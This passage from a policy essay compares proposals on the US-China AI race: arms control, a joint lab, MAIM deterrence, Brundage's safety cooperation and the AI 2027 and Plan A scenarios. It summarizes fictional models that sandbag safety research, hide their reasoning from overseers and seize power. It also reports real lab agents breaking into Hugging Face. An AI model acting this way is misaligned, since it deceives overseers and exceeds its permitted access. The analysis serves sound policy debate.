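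China also has to believe that the offer is sincere, and "containment" is an unfortunate word for it. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (September 2026) relayed the views of Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI share the underlying aim of containing China. A Russian state outlet citing a Chinese state newspaper is poor evidence of what Xi thinks, but it shows how official media can present an American call for restraint. A column in Jewish World Review the same month similarly said that Chinese officials need persuading that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back.

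They would be right to suspect some versions of Adler's idea. If the United States built the dangerous AI, kept it, and prevented China from building its own, that would be dominance, which is a more ambitious aim than winning the race because a country that only wants to win can tolerate China coming second. If both countries accepted the same limits, it would be arms control. Adler's remark that the interest in containment is mutual fits either outcome, because two countries that each want to contain the other may fight instead of signing a treaty. His interest in using treaties before anyone has AGI suggests that he prefers arms control.

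Equal limits are also easier to agree on early. Once the United States had the AI in question, it would have to give up that AI or ask China to trust that the United States would not use it.

### Building it together

In the discussion of his essay, Adler suggested that instead of both yielding, the two countries could agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration, so that both would still have it.

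A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib had proposed a version of this in which a leading American lab and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into a lab they jokingly call OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it so that it stayed ahead of every other lab. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, because the best model is little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

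The joint lab has to be the best in the world to guard against cheating. If the two countries only promised to share their models, each could hand over an inferior one and keep a better one secret. If the joint lab is at the frontier, neither country has to worry that it is behind.

A joint lab would resolve the objection about cost. It wouldn't remove the need for verification, because a government could take what its researchers learned there and secretly train something better. It also wouldn't deal with the nuclear example. A joint lab preserves the balance of power by giving both countries the same AI, but if that AI can disrupt nuclear command systems, both countries gain that ability. They would still have to agree on what the lab must never build.

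Other readers suggested looser arrangements. One thought China's openly published models might help both sides learn from each other until neither had a large advantage. Another thought spying and leaks might have a similar effect and could make imperfect verification easier to accept, though the result wouldn't be very stable. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs, because strict secrecy protects a lead but also makes it harder for China to confirm what the United States isn't building.

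The most thorough objection came from a reader who thought that mutual containment means a commitment by everyone on Earth never to create superintelligence. Adler asked whether the reader thought he disagreed, which suggests that Adler agreed. The reader also argued that such a ban would be unstable, and that all that matters in the end is whether the first superintelligence has good values, whichever country builds it. That would be a reason to care less about China and more about getting the values right. But if Adler was correct in January that no lab knows how to do that, it is also a reason to want more time.

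### What winning and cooperating have in common

In the same exchange, Adler said that if people are going to race with China, he wants them to see what it would take to end the competition, so that they don't mistake something less for a win. He also wants them to notice that much of what they would need to win would help the two countries avoid racing.

Verification is the clearest example of something that both victory and an agreement would require. The United States can't know that it has won until it can confirm that China has stopped. If it can confirm that, the two countries could agree to stop sooner. The verification requirements aren't identical, because a victorious United States could demand inspections that China would never accept from an equal.

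Adler's argument also weakens Aschenbrenner's position. Aschenbrenner opposes an early treaty because of the risk of a secret crash program. Such a program would also threaten an American victory, unless the United States were so far ahead that nothing China built later could hurt it. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could get that far ahead, but Adler's nuclear example is a reason to doubt it.

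One can want both a lead and a deal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other and measures to extend the American lead, partly to increase American leverage.

Adler's remaining proposals would lower the stakes. One is to "harden" the world so that powerful AI can do less damage. If nobody could hack American nuclear command systems, it would matter less whether China had an AI that was good at hacking. The reader who worried about superintelligence thought defenses might work against weaker AI but not against superintelligence, just as a human can't beat the best chess program. Defenses against weaker AI would still be worth having in the meantime.

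The other proposal is international cooperation on safety standards. Adler's former employer, OpenAI, asked for something similar in September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, though it wants the United States to lead. The standards would give countries common ways to measure capabilities and judge safeguards. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that they would not be licenses or approval requirements. They could make each side's AI safer without showing that either side had stopped building anything.

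Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each country should reduce the risks out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Adler's work on hardening could go ahead on those terms, but containment could not.

### Adler's later writing

A week after *Contain and Verify* came out, Adler warned that AI able to help build biological weapons might soon be available from many developers. A treaty between two governments would not be enough to contain that risk.

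Later in 2025 he investigated Nvidia, whose chips are central to the debate over export controls. Think tank researchers had told him they feared retaliation if they published work against the company's interests, and he worried that this fear was distorting debates about AI policy. The title of a forum post linking to the piece, *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach*, goes further than he did. He wrote that he had no conclusive evidence, only a pattern of fear that might or might not be justified. The investigation is consistent with wanting to keep chips from China, but it doesn't establish that he supports the controls.

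None of the early-2026 titles in Reletter's listing of *Clear-Eyed AI* mentions China. Their subjects include AI takeover and whether OpenAI should grade its own safety work. Adler wrote the latest, "The dawning of authoritarian AI", in response to the US Secretary of War summoning an AI company's chief executive.

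## Miles Brundage: compete with China and cooperate on safety

Brundage thinks the United States can't become the only country with very powerful AI, because China will have it too whatever Washington does. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Grace Werner, now his colleague at AVERI, single out Amodei as an advocate of a "unipolar" world, in which only the United States has very advanced AI, and call the idea contrary to the nature of the technology. They want the United States to keep competing hard for the lead while cooperating with China on dangers that threaten both countries.

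### Why a monopoly would not last

Brundage bases his argument on what he saw at OpenAI. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, written in early 2025, he recalls that whenever OpenAI made an advance by scaling up its models, other companies matched it within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually spent much less, because they could learn from published research. He says a developer needs scale, meaning enough computing power and data, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers, but no secret ingredient that a country could guard. China already has the skill, and Brundage and Werner think Washington can delay China from reaching the scale but can't prevent it.

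Even so, Brundage supports export controls on chips, a position much closer to Amodei's than to Sacks's. In an interview with Schneider (2025), *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, he said that people confuse an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. He argued that if having fewer chips were good for AI companies, the United States could help its own by taking their chips away. He also thought chips would matter even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, since the country with more chips could run more copies. He compared this to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute. He would have liked finer controls that allow civilian uses of AI in China and block military ones, but said the Commerce Department lacked the staff to run them.

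Amodei's claim is also narrower than the one Brundage and Werner reject. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published shortly after R1 came out, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips by then, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, "at least temporarily". He wasn't sure their lead would last, but thought it might because AI can help build better AI.

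Washington's inability to hold China back forever doesn't refute Amodei's argument, which depends on the controls working for only a few years. The main dispute is whether a country could use those years to gain a permanent lead. Brundage concedes that an intelligence explosion might leave the United States with dramatically better models, but replies that even in second place China would have very powerful military and economic capabilities. He also can't treat an intelligence explosion as remote. In September 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and much of AI research consists of such tasks.

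### What diminishing returns show

Brundage and Werner give a second reason to expect several powers to have advanced AI. They say ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so the United States can't count on scaling forever.

This doesn't show that China will catch up. In Amodei's illustration of the same kind of curve, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Returns diminish because each further 20 points costs ten times as much as the last. But a country that always has a tenth of the leader's computing power stays 20 points behind until the leader runs out of tasks to improve on. Amodei thinks a factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD.

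Falling costs are a better reason. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about 20 months without buying another chip, provided it learned the new methods. China and others will therefore reach any fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen. But 20 months is a long time if the worry is who is ahead, and it falls within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could decide a war.

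Brundage and Werner are probably right that several powers will have advanced AI, but that doesn't mean those powers will be equals. The case for cooperation doesn't depend on their being equal, because a Chinese lab that loses control of its AI is a danger to Americans even if it is two years behind American labs.

### What Beijing might do if it felt threatened

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe and arm itself in response. Brundage and Werner fear that AI could create one between the United States and China. If the United States uses AI mainly for military supremacy and political influence abroad, for instance to stir up dissent in China, the Communist Party is more likely to see American AI as a threat to its rule. It might then cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, target chokepoints in the chip supply,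 or consolidate its AI industry around a national champion that could overtake the United States. Brundage and Werner think China could build a 5- or 10-gigawatt data center much faster than the United States, because it is better at building power plants.

In April 2025 they did not think Beijing saw AI as a threat to the Party's survival yet. They therefore wanted talks soon, before China had fully mobilized its industry.

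Aschenbrenner expects much the same build-out, but he thinks it will begin as soon as Chinese leaders understand how valuable AGI is, regardless of how Americans talk about it. Brundage and Werner offer no evidence from Chinese decision-making that he is wrong. But their argument holds even if he is partly right, because a Chinese government that was racing anyway would still have less reason to attack Taiwan or skip a safety test if it didn't think losing the race meant losing power.

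### Sabotage as a reason not to try

The month before, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had also rejected an American monopoly in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with a harsher argument. If one state races to build superintelligence, it could lose control of the AI and endanger every other state, or keep control and dictate terms to them. Its rivals stand to lose either way, so they will try to wreck the project before it succeeds.

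Rival states could start by spying on an AI project, then secretly spoil its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program. They could then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They are mainly arguing against a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, but the argument applies equally to Aschenbrenner's Project.

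The two articles describe similar fears between countries but propose different remedies. Brundage and Werner want to remove China's motive to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to know that the other would attack if it tried for a monopoly, since that knowledge keeps both from trying. They suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, and that they build them far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

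MAIM depends on AI projects having weak security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Brundage wants AI projects to become that resistant. In his September 2025 essay, he argues that the United States and China may even benefit from both having strong security against each other, just as each would, on the whole, prefer that the other guard its nuclear weapons well. A government that took his advice would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

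China might also not want to sabotage anything. In the same Perry World House collection as Brundage's essay, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the research and make better use of it, which would require American labs to be running.

### A deal for a dealmaker

What Brundage and Werner actually propose is fairly modest:

- The United States should reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to use AI to destabilize the Party's authority.
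- The Pentagon should look for confidence-building measures, or practical steps that make a military's intentions clearer, to back up the US-led declaration on responsible military AI. Fifty-eight countries had endorsed the declaration; China was not one of them.
- The two governments should make commitments that each can check, probably by tracking computing power, and could learn from the Joint Verification Experiment of the Cold War.
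- Washington should spend money on security that benefits everyone, for example by patching flaws in open-source code on a large scale.

The last of these is the easiest to defend, because it is useful even if China never responds and a foreign government would be unlikely to mistake it for preparation for an attack.

Brundage and Werner pitched this to Trump as an "AI deal". He had said in his inaugural address that he wanted people to remember him as a peacemaker, and the deals of his first term had rested more on shared interests than on shared values. He had also talked about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control. They also argued that leading on safety would make American products more attractive abroad.

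The cleverest part of the pitch is about ideology. Amodei's entente aims to spread democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party fears. An administration that cares less about a liberal international order gives up less by promising to leave the Party alone, so its promise is easier to believe. Other parts have not held up, including the hope that Elon Musk would help shape the policy. He left the administration the next month.

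Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 produced a version of the talks, a new government dialogue on AI safety that the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts among the summit's most important results. But *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the dialogue should remain an exchange of technical practices, without negotiations or discussion of export controls. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) likewise favors a modest approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". Both proposals are much less ambitious than Brundage and Werner's deal.

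### Brundage's September essay and its critics

Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House collection, "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", is gloomier than the April article. He describes four kinds of crisis that fierce, fast competition makes more likely. In a flash war, automated military systems escalate a clash before people can step in. In a preemptive war, a state attacks because it believes a rival's AI is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The other two are a catastrophic attack using AI and a loss of human control.

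Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting the most capable systems from theft, and preventing AI from spreading the means to make weapons of mass destruction. His standard for closed models is that getting a dangerous capability out of the model should cost more than acquiring it some other way. If it doesn't, the developer should give notice before releasing the model.

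The enforcement he has in mind is much tougher than anything in the article with Werner. Countries could get advanced chips only if they passed audits, and suppliers could switch the chips off remotely if a country broke the rules. Violators could also face tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, military threats. He says this differs critically from a preemptive strike because it would punish violations of well-defined standards. That argument works if China has accepted the standards, but otherwise an American threat to switch off its chips is the kind of thing he and Werner warned would push Beijing to extremes.

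Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that speed could make the world safer. She worries about the period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten that period if governments could observe it, and AGI itself might help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold. But rivals in a close race have good reasons to hide their progress. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage's forecast left barely two years to shorten.

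James Fearon's contribution is a bigger challenge to both Brundage and the people he is arguing with. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time, without being able to test the operation beforehand. The threatened country could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory. North Korea has a minuscule economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion.

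If Fearon is right, a country can survive being second to AGI, and the United States will have to live with a powerful China, as Brundage says. But that also gives the country in second place much less reason to start a preemptive war, so one of Brundage's four crises becomes less likely. Such a war is still possible because leaders act on what they believe, even if it's wrong. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI can do, which is difficult when its companies are overselling it to raise money.

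### Would China believe the reassurance?

Mueller also explains that reassurance is hard because foreign governments interpret new evidence to fit their existing suspicions, and go by actions when these differ from words. Brundage wants the United States to tell China that it means no harm while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. By Mueller's reasoning, Chinese officials will judge the United States by the restrictions.

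Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behavior. Brundage's finer-grained export controls could work this way if China got chips for civilian uses only as long as it kept to the terms. China would then have a reason to keep its promises. The United States would have to give up some of its lead, and Amodei would presumably object that this was too much to give up, because he thinks access to millions of chips determines whether China gets AGI at the same time as the United States.

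There is also distrust of Beijing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some critics expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. It also notes that the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and that Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side.

### The nuclear and space comparisons

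Brundage and Werner point to the Cold War to argue that rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons and sales of nuclear power, yet they signed arms control agreements, supported nonproliferation and set up hotlines. This record shows that bitter enemies can make deals about a technology they are competing over, but the timing is less encouraging. Brundage notes in his September essay that the hotlines came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, 17 years into the nuclear age, whereas he expects AI to transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

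Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the collection, think the comparison fails for a deeper reason. States could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the military. An inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Companies and armies use the same AI models, so an inspector who saw enough to check an agreement would also see many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of the institutions Brundage takes as a model. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware.

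Brundage replies that AI depends on advanced chips, which inspectors can count. The chips come from a few suppliers, and large data centers are hard to hide. He admits that knowing where the chips are doesn't tell inspectors what they are used for.

Brundage compares R1 to Sputnik, which he says showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall. Afterwards the space powers competed but still had to keep their satellites from colliding. This is a good parallel for AI accidents, which neither side wants, but a weaker one for limits on dangerous AI, because other countries can track a satellite from the ground and can't track a training run that way. Brundage and Werner's other example, the satellite organization Intelsat, shows American leadership more than cooperation with a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed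 out during the Cold War and founded its own version, Intersputnik.

### Does safety cooperation help the other side?

Some of what makes AI safer also makes it more capable. Safety research led to the method of using human ratings to train chatbots to follow instructions, which made them far more useful. An American lab that shared its best alignment work with a Chinese lab might therefore speed up the Chinese lab's progress. Brundage and Werner accept that safety and capability are deeply intertwined, and don't claim that the two countries should share everything labeled safety.

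*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) sorts kinds of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It argues that shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements may be suitable. Some of Brundage's ideas carry more of these risks than others. Telling China that a major model is about to come out reveals little, but "sharing lessons learned" about alignment, which he recommended after R1, could reveal a lot. Helping China secure its labs might be safe for American technology but would make it harder for American spies to learn what those labs were building.

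Brundage has since worked mostly on checking what AI companies say about themselves. He co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which examines how states could confirm that others are keeping an agreement, and in January 2026 he announced AVERI's launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Werner and Adler, calls for rigorous outside assessments of the leading companies' safety and security. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that competitors need to trust that everyone is following the same standards, so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners, and he hopes audits will help defuse the worst risks of an "AI arms race".

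Audits of American companies don't need China's permission, so this work can go ahead while diplomacy stalls. But a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American auditor's account of what an American lab is doing.

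## Former staff who want development slowed

Brundage wants the United States to keep competing with China while cooperating with it on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI six months before Brundage, thinks the speed of the competition is the main danger, whoever is ahead. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI and is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario it published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes month by month how an invented American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. Fear of a Chinese rival, DeepCent, keeps the people in charge from stopping when they should.

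### China in the scenario

DeepCent starts out about six months behind and short of chips. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a national AI effort and begins merging the best researchers into a collective around DeepCent. Chinese spies think they can steal a finished OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so the leadership passes up the current model and waits for a better one. That model is Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. China steals its weights in February 2027 in less than two hours, because OpenBrain had been defending itself against criminal gangs and wasn't ready for an attack by a state.

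The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data center off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind, and the Pentagon is drawing up plans to bomb Chinese data centers.

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. It gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have an older model design a more transparent successor. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the concerns, a joint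 committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The case for continuing requires only doubt about whether Agent-4 is dangerous and certainty that China is close, not evidence that Agent-4 is safe.

In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody in Washington checks whether China would stop too. Chinese overtures about arms control go nowhere in August, and in October China joins other countries in calling for a pause. By November the American lead has grown to three months, and the Chinese leader, now frightened of misaligned AI himself, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The larger lead seems too good to waste, though the earlier lead of two months had also been a reason to continue because it seemed too small to risk.

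The two countries do sign a deal in 2029, but by then their AIs are negotiating it for their own benefit. The AI that replaces both of them kills nearly everyone in 2030.

In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down. The government concentrates American computing power in one project, outsiders help oversee it, and OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in text people can read. Humans stay in control, though very few people hold the power. AI 2027 presents slowing down as the better of the two choices but does not recommend this ending as a plan.

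### What a scenario can and can't establish

The authors chose how the committee voted. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, and they wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. The exercises and comments made the story more coherent, but they can't show that a real committee would vote the same way or that a real Chinese leader would offer concessions. Detail also makes a story seem more likely than it is. A plot that needs ten independent events, each with an 80 percent chance, has only about an 11 percent chance of happening.

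The committee's dilemma depends mostly on how fast AI is improving. When it votes, Agent-4 is making a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a month's pause would lose about four years of progress. Without an intelligence explosion, the pause would lose only a month of progress, which the committee could accept. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore treat speed as the underlying problem, but it is also what they are least sure about. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, and even when they published, their median dates were somewhat later than 2027. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research.

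The scenario also assumes that advanced models stop reasoning in words. Agent-3 and Agent-4 pass themselves long strings of numbers that people can't read. If the models that automate research still thought in mostly honest English, the authors say, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. The scenario also assumes that the Chinese government is alarmed in mid-2026. When that date came, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously and thought time was on their side.

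The behavior of real decision-makers would be better evidence, and so far it is mixed. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave nearly the same reason as the fictional executives, saying that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. But *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was ahead of both Anthropic and China when it did this.

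### The opposite lesson

A reader who worries mainly about China could finish *AI 2027* wanting better security and a longer lead. If OpenBrain had kept out state hackers, DeepCent would not have had Agent-2. With a year's lead, the committee could have shelved Agent-4 for months. Aschenbrenner had made this argument the year before, with a nearly identical hypothetical about a three-month delay.

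Even the hopeful ending supports this reading to some extent, because American computing power makes it easier to slow down. In the scenario, taking over other American companies' data centers would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent.

The exchange about winning is an implicit answer to Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead of a year or two. A longer lead removes one excuse for not pausing, but the people who hold it may find another. However, the lead at that point in the story is only three months, so the story doesn't show what the committee would do with a year or two.

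Tighter security also has a downside in the scenario. After the theft, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. The public and Congress later learn about Agent-4 only because of a whistleblower. A lab could protect its weights without purging its critics, but a government that believes it is in an arms race may not distinguish carefully between the two.

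### Plan A

The authors kept their own recommendations for a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors calling for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, as part of a deal that would include all the major powers.

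The deal has four main terms:

- Nobody may let automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion.
- Developers publish how they train their models, though not the weights.
- Companies in other countries are free to catch up.
- If the deal collapses, the computing power built under it is destroyed, so that a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

Plan A would not stop AI altogether. In the mid-2030s it would pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment. It forecasts that the economy would double roughly every year in the meantime. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that going too slowly would also be dangerous, because arms control agreements tend to break down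 and the US and China would have to use the time before this one did.

Plan A differs sharply from Aschenbrenner's offer to China, which comes after the United States has effectively won. Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because everyone can read the recipes. It keeps its lead in computing power, some of which the deal locks in. Kokotajlo calls giving up the algorithmic lead a serious concession and thinks it is part of why China might accept.

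This may also be why Washington would refuse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Americans are most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment, and verification would not change that. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can add and remove concessions until both sides are satisfied. That works only if some set of terms satisfies both, and there may be none if each government cares only about its position relative to the other. If both also think that racing could easily end in a catastrophe for everyone, each has a reason to accept terms it would otherwise reject. The chance of a bargain therefore depends heavily on how much the two governments fear losing control of AI.

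The United States and China may not become frightened at the same time. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once it realizes that it can't catch up. He thinks the United States is probably harder to persuade, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. His group has run about 100 war games. In a fair number of them, the two countries agree to shut AI down, usually after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. He compares this to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring, because that alliance was unthinkable until Hitler invaded.

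Kokotajlo is lukewarm about export controls. He thinks they have probably made cooperation less likely, and would either enforce them properly or repeal them. Smuggling worries him most, because a Chinese government that didn't know where its own chips were could not prove it was keeping a deal.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Timewell gives their estimate as 3 to 15 percent. It gives 25 to 50 percent for a race at full speed, the most likely path they consider. Kokotajlo thinks that even if Plan A happened, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

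### A race between American companies

Plan A starts with a treaty, and Kokotajlo now thinks that may have been a mistake. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy in both countries more than their rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agreed and told 80,000 Hours that it was "too DC-brained". The plan assumed that the United States couldn't regulate AI until China did, although many Americans already want regulation whatever other countries do. He would now consider having the United States regulate first, then negotiate with China if China raced ahead anyway.

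He tentatively suggests a law requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and he thinks the law would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The government could check compliance fairly easily, and customers would probably pay a little less for AI.

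The case for slowing development in the US first is stronger if the race is mostly between US companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a model. His resignation thread does not mention China. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

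Others at the AI labs shared Coxon's concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

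Coxon's account suggests an objection to the race framing that Adler and Brundage don't press. If an American lab speeds up mainly because another American lab might overtake it, then beating China isn't its main reason, even if executives cite China to defend the pace. Washington could then relieve most of the pressure without Beijing's consent, by regulating the labs or letting them agree to slow down together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is in "twin arms races", against China and against American competitors who are three to nine months behind. When those competitors ask for regulation to slow it down, they are too late, because the president already sides with OpenBrain.

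Coxon is a good witness to the pressure inside two labs, and his description fits what Adler said about OpenAI. But he doesn't show that this pressure would disappear if the American labs agreed to slow down. Anthropic's staff trust "no one else", which presumably rules out DeepSeek too, and Amodei has written at length about keeping ahead of China. An agreement among American labs would let them slow down until Chinese labs got close, and then the original argument for racing would return. Coxon seems to see this, since he is optimistic about pacing agreements among American companies but doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race. He says preventing one might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

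### Would China take the lead?

Bessent's reply, that China will get ahead if the United States slows down alone, applies to everyone in this group. Kokotajlo answers that much of China's progress is "parasitic" on American progress. Chinese labs can see which ideas work for American companies, such as Anthropic's heavy bet on coding agents. He assumes they also get American secrets through leaks and spying, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He says slowing American AI may therefore be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. Hyams (2026), the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, makes the same argument from outside the labs in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. He adds that Chinese companies own only an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing power.

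This argument supports slowing down much better than it supports stopping. Suppose Chinese labs could manage 40 percent of the current American pace with nothing to copy. They would gain some ground but stay behind if American labs dropped to half speed, whereas they would catch up and pass the American labs if those labs stopped. Kokotajlo claims no more than this, saying that his rule about computing power might let China catch up "maybe a little bit".

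The figure of 40 percent comes from his own scenario. In August 2027 AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. OpenBrain's two-month lead therefore represents about 50 months of ordinary progress. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would need about five months to catch up, or less if its own AI improved on the way. The executives who say that DeepCent is "just two months behind" therefore exaggerate how much a short pause would hurt OpenBrain's position. OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for a few months and probably still be ahead. This supports the authors' argument, but also Aschenbrenner's, because OpenBrain's advantage in computing power is what allows it to pause.

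Kokotajlo also argues that the lead may not be worth having. He thinks advanced AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers, in which case it would hardly matter whose AI it was. To officials who don't believe this, he argues that since Americans want to beat China partly because their own country is a democracy, they should worry about a race that puts an army of superintelligent AIs under one president or one chief executive. Aschenbrenner trusts the American government with superintelligence far more than Kokotajlo does.

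The argument about copying also weakens once Chinese labs have an AI that can do research by itself. They would then depend much less on American ideas, so an American slowdown would do less to hold them back. In the scenario, DeepCent steals such an AI. In reality, a Chinese lab might also build one, or an American company might release one. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, American labs will have fully automated their research by the end of 2028, so a unilateral slowdown that relies on China's need to copy would have to begin well before then.

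## Does racing make accidents and misuse more likely?

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a close race is dangerous because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. But a hurried lab can go wrong in several ways, and a race with China doesn't make all of them more likely, and might make some less likely.

### What hurry does

The simplest danger of racing is that labs have less time to test and study each model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. A lab in fierce competition also has reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

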